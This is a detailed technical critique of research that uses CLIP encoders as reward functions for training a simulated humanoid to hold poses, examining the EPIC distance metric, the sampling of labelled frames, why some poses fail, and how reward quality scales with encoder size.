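The distance between two rewards runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. A reward unrelated to the task gets about 0.71, so a distance of 0.6 is much closer to useless than it looks.

### EPIC distance for a yes-or-no goal

For the humanoid, one reward is the CLIP score of a frame and the other is the human label, which is 1 if the frame shows the pose and 0 if it doesn't. Both depend only on the state the humanoid has reached, so the standard form becomes very simple:

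$$C(R)(x') = R(x') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(X')] - \mathbb{E}[R(X')] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(X')] = R(x') - \mathbb{E}[R(X')]$$

Here, EPIC's canonicalization step only subtracts the average reward. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation, so the EPIC distance depends only on the ordinary correlation between CLIP scores and labels.

We can go one step further because the labels are all 0 or 1. Let $q$ be the share of frames that show the pose, $m_1$ the average CLIP reward on those frames, $m_0$ the average on the others, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the CLIP reward over all frames. The covariance of rewards and labels is $q(1-q)(m_1-m_0)$, and the standard deviation of the labels is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

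$$\rho = \sqrt{q(1-q)}\;\frac{m_1-m_0}{\sigma}$$

The correlation measures how far apart CLIP puts the two groups of frames, relative to how much its scores vary overall. Some invented figures show how it behaves:

| Case | Share of frames showing the pose | Gap $m_1 - m_0$ | $\sigma$ | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Gap doubled, same overall variation | 30% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
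| Gap doubled, same variation within each group | 30% | 0.04 | 0.026 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Starting case with fewer kneeling frames | 3% | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Doubling the gap while $\sigma$ stays at 0.02 reduces the distance from 0.52 to 0.20. For $\sigma$ to stay there, the scores within each group must also become much more consistent, with their standard deviation falling from about 0.018 to 0.008. If the gap doubles and the standard deviation within each group stays the same, the distance falls only to 0.38.

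Anyone repeating the paper's calculation should follow the proof rather than the formula in the lemma. The lemma multiplies the prompt's embedding by the difference between two integrals of image embeddings, one over the goal states and one over the rest. Taken literally, each integral is the average for its group multiplied by that group's share of all states. With average rewards of 0.30 and 0.28 in the starting case, the difference would be 0.3 × 0.30 − 0.7 × 0.28 = −0.106, and the correlation would be about −2.4, which is impossible because a correlation can't be below −1. The proof uses the average within each group, which gives the correct gap of 0.02.

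A caption also describes the gap between the two averages in a histogram of CLIP rewards as the Pearson correlation. The gap must be multiplied by $\sqrt{q(1-q)}/\sigma$ to give the correlation, where $q$ is the fraction of rewards in one of the two groups and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the rewards. Different encoders may spread their scores differently, so a wider gap doesn't by itself show a better reward.

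### Where the labelled frames came from

In the last row of the table, the encoder is the same as in the starting case and gives each kind of frame the same score. The distance is worse only because kneeling frames are rarer in the sample. EPIC distances for two poses are therefore hard to compare unless the samples contain similar shares of successful frames. Comparing several encoders on one fixed set of frames avoids this problem, and this is mainly how Rocamonde and colleagues used the distance.

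To collect the frames, they took the training run with the highest CLIP reward from ViT-bigG-14, the largest encoder. They ran every saved copy of the policy from that run and pooled the images from all the steps. An author then labelled each image using the conditions for the videos. (Another appendix says the frames came from a "pre-trained expert policy", which sounds narrower. Using every saved copy brings in early, clumsy policies as well as the finished one.)

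The labels are also limited because a still image can't show whether a kneeling figure is losing its balance. The video rater could reject a humanoid that was toppling through a kneeling position, but someone labelling a single frame of that moment might have accepted it. A low EPIC distance therefore only shows that CLIP agrees with a person about still images.

The more serious limitation is that all the frames came from one run. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated what can go wrong with a narrow sample in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to get around a wall to a goal. They built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it pays more than the goal does. They then measured its EPIC distance from the true reward on three samples:

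| Source of the sampled steps | EPIC distance of Mirage from the true reward |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.017 |
| An expert policy | 0.00005 |
| A mixture of both | 0.397 |

On the expert's steps, Mirage looks almost perfect. But policies trained on it did much worse than policies trained on the true reward, with an average return of −30.4 compared with −5.2. The expert never went near the spot where the two rewards differ, and random movement rarely got there because the wall was in the way. The mixture of expert and random steps exposed the problem because the expert steps got around the wall and the random ones then strayed from the path to the goal.

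The humanoid frames are more varied than an expert's, but they still contain only positions that one policy reached while optimizing one encoder's reward. A policy trained with another encoder would move toward other positions, including any that its encoder wrongly scores highly, and the sample might not include those. This could make the smaller encoders look better than they are. But the successful kneeling frames are of a kind that ViT-bigG-14 had already rewarded, which could do the same for the largest encoder. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

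### What a low distance can hide

A policy can maximize the CLIP reward and still fail, even when that reward correlates closely with the true reward. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the quality of the best policy under the CLIP reward "depends entirely" on this correlation. In an invented example of 1,000 frames, CLIP gives 0.30 to each of 300 kneeling frames, 0.28 to each of 690 other frames, and 0.32 to each of the remaining ten, which show the humanoid in a contortion that isn't kneeling. The correlation is 0.91 and the EPIC distance is 0.21, which looks excellent. But a policy that learns to hold the contortion earns the highest possible CLIP reward, and a rater would give it a success rate of 0%.

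The ten frames count as only 1% of the data in the correlation, but they matter more in training because the learning algorithm searches for whatever scores highest. *FOUNDER* (2025), which trains agents from text descriptions using a learned simulation of the environment, says of its own rewards that rating bad behaviour highly does far more harm than failing to recognise some good behaviour. It therefore reports precision (the share of frames rated as successes that are real successes) separately from recall (the share of real successes that the reward recognises). Rocamonde and colleagues could have computed both from the labels they already had.

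Correlation with human labels can also understate how useful a reward is for training. Suppose CLIP gives a half-kneeling humanoid a higher reward than a standing one. This partial credit guides the learning algorithm toward kneeling, but the human label is 0 for both frames, so the extra variation lowers the correlation. A reward that is the same for every pose except perfect kneeling would get an EPIC distance of 0, but the humanoid might never reach that pose by chance.

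There is a mathematical guarantee behind EPIC, but it is too loose to settle the matter here. Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is best for one reward loses at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

in return under the other reward $R$. The number $K$ says how well the sample covers the steps that the best policies take. It is 1 at the very least, and it grows without limit if those policies go where the sample doesn't. Take $\gamma = 0.95$, as in the humanoid runs, and an EPIC distance of 0.20 with 30% kneeling frames, so that $\|R\|_2$, the root mean square of the labels, is about 0.55. Even with $K = 1$, the loss could be as large as 36. A humanoid that knelt perfectly forever would earn a return of only 20, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

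### Later criticism and other measures

Researchers have since found weaknesses in EPIC and proposed alternatives, but not all of their criticism applies to the humanoid. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues object that EPIC's standard form averages over steps that could never happen, such as a robot jumping across a room in an instant. A learned reward may give such steps meaningless scores. In a task with a simulated robot arm, EPIC placed a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182, on steps from random movement), although policies trained on the preference reward earned an average return of 33, against 82 for the regression reward. The objection doesn't apply to the CLIP reward, which depends on one state at a time. Each frame shows a position the humanoid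 reached, so no impossible step enters the calculation.

Their replacement, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to consider only realistic steps. It would probably work poorly for the humanoid. Wulfe and colleagues report that DARD becomes sensitive to noise when neighbouring steps have nearly equal rewards, as in robot tasks with short time steps and smooth rewards. The humanoid's frames are only 0.015 seconds apart by default.

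The criticism by Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, including Gleave, in *STARC* (2023) is harder to answer. They argue that we should compare the return a policy loses with the difference in return between the best and worst policies. If the best policy could keep the humanoid on one leg only for an instant, a policy that missed that instant would lose everything there was to gain, however small the absolute loss. They prove that EPIC gives no guarantee about losses measured this way. They also prove that two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank every policy identically, so a high distance doesn't prove that a reward is bad.

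Skalse and colleagues tested their own family of measures, STARC, on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random problems. EPIC distance was a decent indicator of lost return, with a correlation of 0.778, but DARD reached 0.782 and a comparable STARC measure reached 0.856. STARC's advantage may shrink on a body like the humanoid's. In a continuous robot-arm task, the researchers had to estimate the STARC distance from samples, and they got about 0.9 for two equivalent rewards whose true distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the tested rewards in the expected order.

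Another measure drops still frames altogether. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank whole episodes and compare this with the ranking by return. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T_r)(P+Q+T_h)}}$$

where $P$ counts the pairs of episodes that the person and the reward put in the same order, $Q$ counts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and $T_r$ and $T_h$ count the pairs tied only by the reward or only by the person. It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a person prefers an episode of steady kneeling to one in which the humanoid kneels and then falls, and prefers both to one in which it just stands. If the CLIP return puts standing above kneeling and falling, two pairs agree and one doesn't, so the coefficient is 1/3. This would have suited the humanoid well, since it takes account of how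 long a pose lasts and needs no true reward.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) later applied the coefficient to a humanoid, comparing five ways of learning a reward for a standing task and finding values from −0.01 to 0.63 against the simulator's own reward. The sampling problem remains, however. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient because training policies was too resource-intensive in its environments, and calls it a strong measure only if the set of episodes is large and diverse. The paper considers it an advantage that the coefficient reflects the ranking of all episodes and not just the top ones, but with a reward like the one with ten contorted frames, the problem lies in the top ones.

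### A stricter test

Most of these problems would be fairly easy to fix. Several raters who did not work on the project could watch the videos in random order, without knowing which encoder had supplied the reward or which policies the researchers expected to succeed. They could record how many steps the humanoid spent in the pose instead of choosing among five groups. The paper could then report the average time in the pose and how often the raters agreed, alongside the success rate.

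The researchers could also evaluate the best policy from each seed, not just the best policy across all four seeds. With eight poses, four seeds and 100 episodes per policy, they would have 3,200 episodes to rate. These would last 80 minutes in total at the simulator's default speed, but rating them carefully would take several times longer.

The labelled frames used to compute the EPIC distance should come from policies trained with each encoder being compared, from random movement, and from policies from failed runs. The frames that each encoder scores highest should also be checked separately by hand, because training on that encoder's reward will push the policy towards them.

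## Which poses were learned and which failed

Rocamonde and colleagues report the following success rates. Each comes from 100 episodes of one policy, trained with the largest encoder and no regularization.

| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
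| Arms crossed | 0% |

Some of the five perfect scores are stronger evidence of learning than others. By default the humanoid starts upright, and at the simulator's default speed an episode lasts 1.5 seconds, so it succeeds at standing up if it doesn't fall for about 0.75 seconds. The paper gives no score for an untrained policy, so we can't tell how much the reward contributed to this result. Kneeling, the lotus position and the splits are better evidence, because the humanoid has to leave its starting position and reach a pose it would rarely end up in by collapsing. Raising the arms shows that the humanoid can control its arms while standing, and that CLIP can reward it for doing so.

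A score of 0% can include partial success. For crossed arms and one-legged standing, the rater must have put all 100 episodes in the groups for 0 or 25 steps (or 50, if the stricter reading of the cut-off is right). Lindner and colleagues show a picture of each pose and write that the robot can "briefly perform" them but not competently. At default speed, 25 steps last less than 0.4 seconds.

Hands on hips was a different kind of partial success, since the same policy managed it in 64 of 100 episodes, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. In some of the failures, the humanoid probably put its hands on its chest, which the rating condition doesn't count as a success.

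### Encoder, learning algorithm or body

A pose can fail because of the encoder, the learning algorithm or the body, and each would leave different traces:

| Where the fault lies | What we would expect to see | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder scores the pose no higher than a similar one | The humanoid settles in the similar pose and earns a high, steady reward there | A better encoder, a clearer picture or another prompt |
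| The learning algorithm doesn't find the pose, or doesn't hold it | A picture of the true pose scores well above what the policy earns | Longer training, other settings or an easier start |
| The body can't do it | Training fails even with an exact reward computed from the joints | A different body |

The falls described earlier are the clearest example of a fault in the learning algorithm, and they happened in poses the humanoid had learned. David Lindner, the project's leader, blamed policy optimization when he answered the reader's question about the falls. He noted that the CLIP reward drops when the humanoid falls, and that a curriculum of progressively longer episodes made falls rarer.

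The curriculum is stronger evidence than the drop in reward. The drop shows that CLIP scores the pose higher than the fall, but not that the body could have stayed up. The curriculum changed the training but not the encoder or the body, and the falls became rarer. However, Lindner gave no figures and didn't say which poses he had tried the curriculum on.

The paper has no plot of the CLIP reward over an episode for the three failed poses, where it would have been most useful. Rocamonde and colleagues tried other prompts, other settings and regularization for these poses, without success. This is only weak evidence against bad wording or bad settings as the cause, since the paper gives few details of these attempts.

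### Crossed arms and hands on hips

Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that both poses look too much like ordinary standing for the CLIP models of the time to detect the difference. They offer no measurement to support this, but some of their other results are consistent with it.

The humanoid put its hands on its hips in most episodes, and Lindner and colleagues' picture shows it briefly crossing its arms, so the limits of its body probably don't explain why it failed to learn the crossed-arms pose.

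The scores for the three arm poses also fall in the order we would expect if CLIP relied on the humanoid's outline. Raised arms, which change the outline a lot, scored 100%. Hands on hips, which pushes the elbows out to the sides, scored 64%. Crossed arms, which lie in front of the torso and barely change the outline, scored 0%. However, these are only three poses, and crossing the arms is also a harder movement because one forearm has to pass in front of the other.

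The humanoid briefly crossed its arms and then let go, which suggests that the reward for keeping them crossed was not much higher. Keeping the arms crossed should be fairly easy compared with staying upright, which the humanoid learned to do. If CLIP had given clearly higher rewards for crossed arms, we would expect a policy that had found the position to stay in it.

However, the encoder need not be blind to crossed arms for this to happen. Suppose CLIP gives 0.300 to a standing humanoid with its arms hanging, 0.305 to one with crossed arms, and 0.290 to the awkward positions in between. Crossing the arms takes 20 steps. Compared with standing still, a humanoid that crosses its arms loses 0.010 in each of the first 20 steps and gains 0.005 in each of the remaining 80:

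$$-0.010\sum_{k=0}^{19}\gamma^k + 0.005\sum_{k=20}^{99}\gamma^k$$

| Discount $\gamma$ | Cost of the first 20 steps | Gain from the other 80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.128 | 0.035 | −0.093 |
| 0.99 | −0.182 | 0.226 | 0.044 |

In an example with invented scores, CLIP rates crossed arms highest, but the best policy leaves the arms hanging at the discount of 0.95 that Rocamonde and colleagues used, and crosses them only when the discount is raised to 0.99. The trained policy can therefore fail to reflect a small preference in the encoder even when the algorithm works correctly. A larger encoder would be only one of several possible remedies.

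Hands on hips is probably a milder case of the same problem. All 100 episodes came from one policy trained on one reward, so the reward must have favoured the pose at least some of the time. The 36 failures came from differences in the starting position, the policy's random choices, or both. If CLIP scored hands on the hips only slightly above hands on the chest, the policy would have gained little reward by correcting an arm that ended up in the wrong place.

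### Standing on one leg

Rocamonde and colleagues write that standing on one leg is very hard to learn and might even be impossible in the simulation, because the humanoid's feet are round. The humanoid also has no ankle joints, which people use constantly to balance on one foot. It would have to balance on a small area of contact by moving its hips, torso, arms and free leg.

"Impossible" still seems too strong, given how short the episodes are. Treat the humanoid as a rigid body tipping over a single point, with its centre of mass one metre up. If it starts from rest at a small lean $\theta_0$, then after $t$ seconds the lean is roughly

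$$\theta(t) = \theta_0\cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $h$ is the height of the centre of mass. Over 0.75 seconds, the time needed for a success, the lean grows about fivefold. A lean of 1 degree becomes about 5 degrees, which would probably still look like standing. A lean of 6 degrees becomes about 30, which would not.

The difficult part is therefore moving the body's weight over one foot before lifting the other, and the humanoid has the first half of the episode to do that. If it did this well, it could almost meet the cut-off without any further balancing, though the rater might still have rejected a slow topple because the condition for this pose rules out losing balance. This rough calculation doesn't prove that the pose can be learned, but it makes the learning algorithm at least as plausible a cause of the failure as the feet.

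The encoder may also have contributed. A foot two centimetres off the floor is enough for the rater but hardly changes the image. CLIP probably gives a higher reward when the knee is lifted high, as in photographs of people standing on one leg, and that position is harder to balance in.

The explanation about round feet also contradicts the paper's abstract, which attributes the failures to "known capability limitations of current VLMs". The body of the paper first suggests that CLIP's limitations explain all three failures, then suggests in the next paragraph that one of them comes from the feet. If the feet are the problem, no encoder will teach this humanoid to stand on one leg. The abstract also predicts that future VLMs will be more useful as rewards, but this failure supports that prediction only if the encoder caused it.

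### How well CLIP-type encoders distinguish poses

Outside robotics, researchers have measured how well such encoders recognise body positions, though mostly with coarser categories than crossed arms. In *Language as a Label*, Tang and Jacob (2025) used 285 photographs of people sitting, standing, or walking/running. They gave each encoder one sentence per category and counted how often the best-matching sentence was correct. They also varied the wording, using a plain label, a short description of the action ("a person standing still and upright"), or a description of the limbs ("legs straight and torso vertical").

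| Wording | CLIP (ViT-B/32) | MetaCLIP 2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label | 71.2% | 68.8% | 36.5% |
| Action | 52.6% | 55.1% | 31.6% |
| Limb positions | 62.8% | 56.5% | 31.2% |

Guessing would get about 33%. MetaCLIP 2 and SigLIP are later relatives of CLIP, and SigLIP did hardly better than guessing.

Standing caused much of the trouble. CLIP got 90.7% right when it had two categories to choose from, sitting and walking/running, but only 71.2% when standing was added. Part of the drop is because three categories are harder to guess than two, but CLIP also fell from 0.81 to 0.57 on a scale that adjusts for this, where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score. Some of the errors are understandable, since a person photographed mid-step can look as if they are standing.

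Describing the limbs in the prompt worsened the results for all three encoders. This fits with Rocamonde and colleagues' failure to fix the failed poses by rewording the prompts. It also suggests that a prompt about forearms and elbows would not easily have fixed crossed arms, although Tang and Jacob tested a much smaller CLIP model than the one used to train the humanoid.

The humanoid's size in the picture may also matter. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Pre-training for Human Activity Recognition in Still Images* (2025), CLIP outperformed the other models compared but still misclassified people who appeared at very low resolution. ViT-bigG-14 divides a picture 224 pixels wide into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. If the humanoid filled half the height of the frame, each forearm would be about one square long. The encoder would have to recognise crossed arms from a handful of squares, most of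 which would also show the torso.

Part of the difficulty may lie in matching words with limbs rather than seeing the limbs. In *PoseScript*, Delmas, Weinzaepfel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to match written descriptions with three-dimensional human poses. Like CLIP, it had two encoders with a shared embedding space, but the second encoder took exact joint rotations as input, so it didn't have to recognise anything in a picture. They trained it first on captions that a program generated from joint positions, and then on descriptions written by people.

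On 1,234 poses that people had described in about 50 words each, the best version of the model ranked the correct pose first for 22% of the descriptions and in the top ten for 63%. Delmas and colleagues say their models do poorly on upside-down poses and on self-contact, where one body part touches another, because the training data contained few examples. Crossed arms and hands on hips both involve self-contact. CLIP may not have the same shortage, because its training data are very different and surely include many people with crossed arms. But the ranking results show that relating words to limbs can be difficult even when the limbs are fully visible.

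Training on pose data seems to help. *LLaVA-Pose* (2025) took an existing VLM that gives written answers to questions about pictures and fine-tuned it on instructions that included keypoints, the positions of a person's joints. The fine-tuned model scored higher overall on questions about human poses and actions than several general VLMs, including Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The gain came from information about joints rather than a larger model, though the paper did not use the model as a reward.

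All this evidence has a further limitation, because recognising a pose is not the same as rewarding it. Tang and Jacob asked which of several sentences best fits one picture. A reward has to show which of many pictures best fits one sentence. These invented scores show how an encoder can pass the first test and fail the second:

| Picture | "arms crossed" | "standing up" |
|---|---|---|
| Arms crossed | 0.29 | 0.27 |
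| Arms hanging | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The encoder classifies both pictures correctly, since each scores highest with the correct sentence. But a humanoid rewarded for "arms crossed" gets a reward of 0.30 with its arms hanging and 0.29 with them crossed.

### A direct check

The simplest way to find out whether CLIP caused a failure would be to put the humanoid in the pose by hand and check the CLIP reward. Rocamonde and colleagues made a similar check on the simpler problems by plotting the reward against the angle of the pole or the position of the car. They report no such plot for the humanoid's failed poses, so what follows is a proposal.

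For crossed arms, it could go like this:

1. Set the joint angles directly, without running the physics, so that the humanoid stands with its arms crossed. Do the same for similar poses, such as arms hanging, hands touching in front of the body, hands on the chest and hands on the hips.
2. Render each pose with the camera and textures used in training, in many slightly different versions that vary the lean of the body and the direction it faces.
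3. Score every picture against the goal prompt with ViT-bigG-14, and compare the gap between crossed arms and the best of the other poses with the variation among versions of the same pose.
4. Move the arms from hanging to crossed in small steps and plot the score along the way.

If crossed arms score no higher than hanging arms, the problem is the encoder. If they score clearly higher, and also higher than the rewards the trained policy earned, the learning algorithm failed to find a better pose. A dip in the plot would suggest the problem in the earlier example, where the reward lost in reaching the pose exceeds the reward gained from it. The check needs no training, and a few thousand images are about as many as CLIP processed in a single batch during each run.

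The same pictures could test "a humanoid robot standing up" as the baseline prompt in place of "a humanoid robot", which would target the suspected confusion more directly. In the last table, subtracting the "standing up" score, which is roughly what regularization at full strength does, gives 0.02 for crossed arms and −0.03 for hanging arms, which puts them in the right order. Regularization failed on these poses, but Rocamonde and colleagues report results for only one baseline, so a different one could still work.

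A training run with an exact reward in place of CLIP would test whether the humanoid can stand on one leg, which hand-made pictures can't show because they leave out the physics. This reward is easy to write because the simulator already reports the contact forces on each foot. It would give one point for every timestep on which the torso is upright and only one foot presses on the floor. If the humanoid learned the pose with the same algorithm and settings, that would rule out its round feet as the cause of the failure and point to the CLIP reward. If it failed, the feet and the learning algorithm would both remain possible causes, and Lindner's curriculum of lengthening episodes would be a sensible next step.

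## Choosing the encoder: the comparison of four CLIP sizes

A better encoder might fix the failures on crossed arms and hands on hips, but Rocamonde and colleagues compared encoders only on kneeling. They trained the humanoid with rewards from four CLIP models of different sizes, using two random seeds for each, half as many as in the main experiment. The rater judged 100 episodes per encoder in the same way as before.

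### The four encoders

The smallest encoder, RN50, is one of OpenAI's original CLIP models. It processes images with a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that slides small filters over the picture to detect patterns. The other three are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut the picture into squares and relate the squares to one another. They come from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP models on public data. In their names, L, H and bigG stand for large, huge and giant, and 14 is the width of each square in pixels.

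*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont et al., 2022) gives the sizes of the OpenCLIP models. Wortsman's *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* (2023) describes how he and his colleagues trained the largest.

| Encoder | Parameters | Training data | Pairs seen in training | Multiply-adds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | about 100 million | 400 million private pairs (OpenAI) | about 13 billion | far fewer than the others |
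| ViT-L-14 | 428 million | 2.3 billion public pairs (LAION-2B) | 32–34 billion | 88 billion |
| ViT-H-14 | 986 million | LAION-2B | 32–34 billion | 191 billion |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 2.54 billion | LAION-2B | about 39 billion | 533 billion |

The parameter counts include both the image and text encoders. Training repeats each image-text pair many times, so the number of pairs seen exceeds the number in the dataset. The figure for RN50 assumes that OpenAI trained it for as long as its own L/14 model.

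The difference in training compute between the models is harder to determine. Cherti and colleagues report about 123,000 GPU-hours for ViT-L-14 and 230,000 for ViT-H-14. Based on the training speeds Wortsman gives, ViT-bigG-14 took roughly 280,000 to 300,000, only about a quarter more than ViT-H-14. It needed so little compute for its size partly because the team left out half of each picture during most of the training. *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023) instead multiplies the compute needed to run each model by the number of pairs it saw, and estimates that ViT-bigG-14 took about five times as much compute as ViT-H-14.

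Rocamonde and colleagues caption their plot of reward quality as showing "VLM training compute", but its horizontal axis shows the number of parameters. ViT-bigG-14 has 2.6 times as many parameters as ViT-H-14, but its training used between 1.2 and 5 times as much compute, depending on the method of counting. A trend that is a straight line when plotted against parameters may therefore not be straight when plotted against compute.

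### A gradual improvement and a sudden success

The success rate on kneeling was 0% with RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, and 100% with ViT-bigG-14.

The EPIC distance between the CLIP reward and the human labels changed much more gradually, falling with each increase in encoder size. Rocamonde and colleagues describe the decline as close to linear in the logarithm of size. The marks on the distance axis run from 0.4, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.68, to 0.6, which corresponds to 0.28. The largest encoder's reward was therefore far from perfectly correlated with the labels, but the policy trained on it still knelt in every episode.

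A gradual improvement in the encoder can produce a jump in the results because the learning algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest reward. The humanoid learns to kneel only if kneeling earns more reward than every other pose it can find.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of the labelled frames show kneeling, 5% show a low crouch with the knees off the floor, and 65% show other positions. Four encoders each give the crouch an average score of 0.280 and the other positions an average of 0.250. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.015. The encoders differ only in their average score for kneeling, which rises by 0.006 from each encoder to the next.

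| Encoder | Kneeling | Crouching | EPIC distance | Pose with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.264 | 0.280 | 0.59 | Crouching |
| B | 0.270 | 0.280 | 0.53 | Crouching |
| C | 0.276 | 0.280 | 0.47 | Crouching |
| D | 0.282 | 0.280 | 0.42 | Kneeling |

The EPIC distance falls by about the same amount from each encoder to the next. A policy that finds the pose with the highest reward and holds it will crouch with A, B and C and kneel with D, so its success rate is 0% with the first three and 100% with D. The score for kneeling rises by 0.006 from C to D, as it does at each earlier step, but this time the increase takes it past the score for crouching.

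Rocamonde and colleagues write that it is difficult to predict the exact point at which the humanoid can learn the task. In the invented example, this point is hard to predict from the EPIC distance but easy to predict from the gap between kneeling and crouching, which shrinks from 0.016 to 0.010 to 0.004 and should change sign at the next size. In practice, prediction is difficult because nobody knows beforehand which pose will be the strongest competitor.

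There is a little evidence that something like this happened. Lindner and colleagues mention that preliminary experiments with smaller CLIP models produced behaviour that looked like reward hacking, which disappeared entirely with bigger models. They don't say which poses or encoders were involved. A humanoid that holds a crouch because CLIP scores crouching above kneeling would fit the description.

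A weak reward can also fail when no other pose competes. Variation between frames can hide it, or the humanoid can lose more reward on the way to the pose than it gains by reaching it, as in the earlier example with crossed arms. Both problems lessen as the encoder separates kneeling from other poses more clearly, and either could cause a fairly sudden change from failure to success.

### Is the jump produced by the measure?

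Rocamonde and colleagues compare their result with a pattern in large language models that Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues described in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). As a model gets larger, its average error in predicting text falls smoothly and predictably, but its ability to do a particular task can appear suddenly.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo challenged part of this picture in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), where they argued that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how they are measured. If a task requires ten digits and an answer counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right 60% of the time will get under 1% of answers right. At 80% per digit it will get 11% right, and at 95% it will get 60%. The model improves steadily at predicting digits, but its score stays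 near zero and then rises sharply. Scoring each digit separately would remove the jump.

The 50-step rule for the humanoid is the same kind of cut-off. Policies that knelt for 5, 20, 40 and 90 of the 100 steps in every episode would produce the reported scores. We would need the average time spent kneeling with each encoder to find out whether the cut-off caused the jump.

Rocamonde and colleagues publish histograms of the rater's original five-group labels and describe the difference there between ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14 as "stark". The jump is visible without the 50-step rule, so the cut-off is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though five groups are still a coarse measure.

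The rest of Schaeffer and colleagues' argument applies less easily to the humanoid. In the digits example, both measures score the same answers, but here the EPIC distance measures a reward and the success rate measures a policy trained on that reward. The EPIC distance can therefore improve smoothly while the success rate jumps because of a real change in the policy. In the invented example, the humanoid switches from crouching to kneeling. A finer measure, such as the height of its knees, might make that change look smaller but would not turn it into a steady trend.

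We also can't tell how sharp the jump is. Rocamonde and colleagues call it a "sharp phase transition", but they tested nothing between 986 million and 2.54 billion parameters, so success could have climbed gradually from 0% to 100% over that range. Most of the scores in the main experiment also suggest that a single policy tends to either learn a pose or not, so testing one policy per encoder might show a sudden jump even if the share of runs that learn to kneel rises gradually. Training twenty policies per encoder and counting how many kneel would show the curve much better than rating 100 episodes of one policy.

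An encoder suitable for filling the gap, ViT-g-14, already existed (the small g distinguishes it from bigG). Beaumont (2022) announced it in *Large Scale OpenCLIP*, together with the L and H models, more than a year before the humanoid paper. It has 1.37 billion parameters, more than ViT-H-14, but its training processed only about 13 billion pairs and took less than half as many GPU-hours. On ImageNet, a standard test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, it scores slightly lower than ViT-H-14, 76.7% against 78.0%.

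Parameters, training compute and ImageNet accuracy all rise together across the four encoders in the study, so their effects on reward quality can't be separated. Testing ViT-g-14 would have helped, because it should do better than ViT-H-14 if the number of parameters determines reward quality, and worse if training compute or general accuracy matters more.

### From kneeling to the other poses

Rocamonde and colleagues claim more than they tested. They write that they could learn the tasks in the paper's opening figure only with the largest publicly available CLIP model. The figure shows four poses: raised arms, the lotus position, the splits and kneeling. But Lindner and colleagues, who include the same researchers, say in their own account that they did not explicitly evaluate scaling on other tasks, because human evaluation is expensive. They expected similar results. (ViT-bigG-14 may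 not have been the largest public model either, since Sun, Fang and colleagues (2023) had described a CLIP model with 5 billion parameters seven months earlier.)

The expectation is reasonable, and the researchers may have had some informal grounds for it from their preliminary experiments with smaller models. An encoder that fails on kneeling may well fail on the lotus position too. However, raised arms and the splits look so distinctive that both may be easier to reward than kneeling, and a smaller encoder might have been enough for either.

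It is also uncertain whether larger encoders help with poses that depend on small spatial details, such as crossed arms. Cherti and colleagues tested their models on 35 image-classification datasets, including several about counting, distance and orientation. These are the results for two of the encoders used on the humanoid, with the score a model would get by guessing evenly among the options:

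| Test | Guessing | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: what the photograph shows | 0.1% | 75.2% | 78.0% |
| CLEVR: how many objects | 12.5% | 31.1% | 27.8% |
| CLEVR: how far away the nearest object is | 16.7% | 16.1% | 16.8% |
| KITTI: how far away the nearest vehicle is | 25% | 22.9% | 11.1% |
| dSprites: which way a shape is turned | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Doubling the number of parameters improved recognition of ordinary photographs but not scores on the four spatial tests. On three of those tests, both models did about as well as guessing or worse.

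The gains from ViT-H-14 to ViT-bigG-14 were also uneven. According to Wortsman, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 69.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, but only from 78.0% to 80.1% on ImageNet, and it fell from 72.9% to 71.6% on handwritten digits. These changes are all far smaller than the change from 0% to 100% on kneeling, so no one could have predicted from ordinary test scores which encoder could train the humanoid.

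The best explanation for the spatial results is that captions rarely give distances or angles, but often include phrases like "kneeling" and "arms crossed". Larger CLIP models could therefore be better at recognising poses while still being poor at measuring distances. This is plausible and fits the kneeling result, but it would take a comparison on crossed arms to show that the same encoder size, or any size, works for that pose.

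### Differences other than size

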